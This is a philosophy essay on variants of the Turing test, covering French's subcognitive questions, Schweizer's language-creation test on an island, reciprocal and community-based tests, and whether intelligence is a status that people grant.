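The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that any two intelligent agents could hold some kind of conversation with suitable translators. The café robot might be able to translate if it were the same type as the islanders and went to live on the island. But the judges would have to trust its translations, and it could not teach the islanders English before the test ended.

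### Is the ordinary test already too hard?

In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) argued that we don't need Schweizer's test or Harnad's, because the typed conversation is already too hard. He imagined a committee that certifies people as strong if they can lift a 5,000-pound rock with their bare hands. Critics object that someone might do it by a trick, so the committee raises the weight to 25 tonnes. Anyone who lifted either rock would certainly be strong, but nobody ever will, so neither test is useful.

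French thought that an interrogator could always expose a machine with what he called subcognitive questions, which draw on associations people have built up without noticing. For example, how good is "Flugly" as a name for a glamorous actress, or for a teddy bear? How good are dry leaves as hiding places? The interrogator first asks a long list of such questions to a large sample of people from the same population as the human contestant. She then asks both contestants the same questions and picks as human the one whose answers are statistically closer to the sample's.

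She can even test for a human body. In one of French's questions, contestants must press their palms together, fold down only the two middle fingers so the knuckles touch, and then try to move the other fingers apart. People find that they can't separate their ring fingers. A machine without hands would have to know a great deal about human muscles to give the same answer.

Oppy and Dowe doubt that people agree about such associations as much as French supposed. At least one of them thinks "Flugly" would be a terrible name for a teddy bear, because it resembles a rude word from their university days. They also suggest that a learning machine might pick up these associations as children do. Language models have since learned from enormous amounts of text written by people with those associations, which makes this suggestion more plausible than it was in 2000.

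French called the chances of any machine ever passing his test "virtually non-existent". Language models have now passed for human in typed conversations of five and 15 minutes, but French's test is much stricter. Jones and Bergen's interrogators, unlike his, had no list of ratings to check the answers against. When Zhao and colleagues compared answers statistically, they could usually tell GPT-5's from a person's. French may therefore still be right that machines would fail against interrogators who prepare as carefully as his.

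French's argument works less well against Schweizer. French treats the Truly Total Turing Test as a more demanding version of the ordinary test, but it doesn't require machines to resemble us. He says that a man born with eyes on his knees would fail a strict typed test, because he would give unusual answers about long trousers and falling off bicycles. A population of such people could still create a language. If the ordinary test is too closely tied to human life, as French believes, that is a reason to look for one that other kinds of mind could pass.

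### Letting the machines judge, or join in

In Turing's game, only the human interrogator judges. Fintan Mallory has suggested, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that intelligence may depend on agents recognising one another. Mallory has proposed a reciprocal test in which every participant, human or machine, has two five-minute conversations with each of the others. Everyone then says which of the others were people. With ten participants, this would take seven and a half hours if only one pair talked at a time.

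The reciprocal test adds a check on whether a machine can recognise another mind. To pass, a machine has to judge well and also convince the others. Judging well is not enough, because websites already use simple programs to tell people from machines, and nobody thinks those programs are intelligent. The same idea could help with the robots on the island. If they consulted some of their number and ignored a loudspeaker that played random signals, that would be evidence that they understood one another, even if no human understood them. The evidence would be fairly weak, since a simple program can also accept some signals and reject others.

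In *Intelligence is not deception*, Pantsar (2025) objects that Turing's game rewards machines for pretending. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of its judges by posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave them a reason to overlook its odd answers. Pantsar proposes a Community-based intelligence test (CBIT) instead, in which a machine joins an existing online community, such as a group of mathematicians, and takes part in its work for perhaps a couple of years. The other members don't know that it is a machine or that they are in a test. At the end, the researchers reveal that one of the recent members was a machine and ask the others to identify it.

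The test still involves some deception, since the machine needs a human-looking name and email address, but its developers train it to do mathematics, not to pass for a person. Pantsar had no plans to run the test and thought researchers would first have to consider the ethics of hiding a machine in a community and the harm it might do there.

CBIT adds time and a real shared practice. Over two years, a machine could accept corrections, correct others and become someone they consult, which a social externalist would find more interesting than a five-minute conversation. The scoring is less satisfactory, because a machine that proved fifty theorems in a morning would give itself away and fail for being too good. Pantsar also describes a version that avoids this problem by having members rate one another's intelligence. But in both versions the machine joins a community that people created,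 so the result would not show what its own kind could do.

### Intelligence as something people grant

Turing sometimes wrote as if intelligence depended partly on the observer. In 1948 he called it an "emotional concept" and said that one person might regard a machine as intelligent while another, who had worked out the rules of its behaviour, did not. In 1950 he predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Diane Proudfoot takes him to mean that a thing's intelligence depends on how it strikes normal observers in suitable conditions, much as a joke is funny if it makes people laugh. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Wheeler opposes this interpretation.

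If intelligence is partly a social status, then parity may depend partly on whether people grant it. People in one society might come to argue with the café robot, take its advice and treat it as an equal, without caring what a few hundred similar robots could do on an island. A more suspicious society might demand Schweizer's test first. On this view, neither society need be wrong about the robot.

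It is difficult to accept that social recognition settles whether a robot has a mind comparable to ours. Societies have often refused to recognise other human beings as their equals, and if recognition settled the matter, it would be hard to explain how those societies were mistaken. Social acceptance may well affect which practices a robot can join, and therefore what it can think about. But whether robots as a kind could create a language depends on what they can do, and people can't give them that ability or take it away by changing their attitude.

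### What failure would leave open

Suppose that robots of the café robot's type fail to create a language like ours on one island after another, under conditions in which people would probably have succeeded. We could reasonably conclude that they lack an important human ability, but not that the café robot has no thoughts. Apes and crows have never created such a language either, yet they solve problems and draw inferences. The café robot would still take burning hamburgers off the grill, and we would still have the same reasons to say that it believed they were burning.

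The test also does not examine feelings, which Schweizer asked about separately in *Could There be a Turing Test for Qualia?* (2012). "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the taste of coffee. Hardly anyone doubts that dogs feel pain when someone treads on their paws, though they have no language of their own. A population of robots might also create a sophisticated language without feeling anything.

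Most people think hurting a dog is wrong because the dog suffers, regardless of what dogs as a kind have achieved. If the café robot can suffer, other robots' failure to invent a language wouldn't excuse hurting it. We don't raise children without language to see what they will do, because it would harm them. If there is a serious chance that isolation or injury could make the robots on the island suffer, the testers would need to take this into account before they began, and a simulation of 20,000 years could involve a very large number of robot lives.
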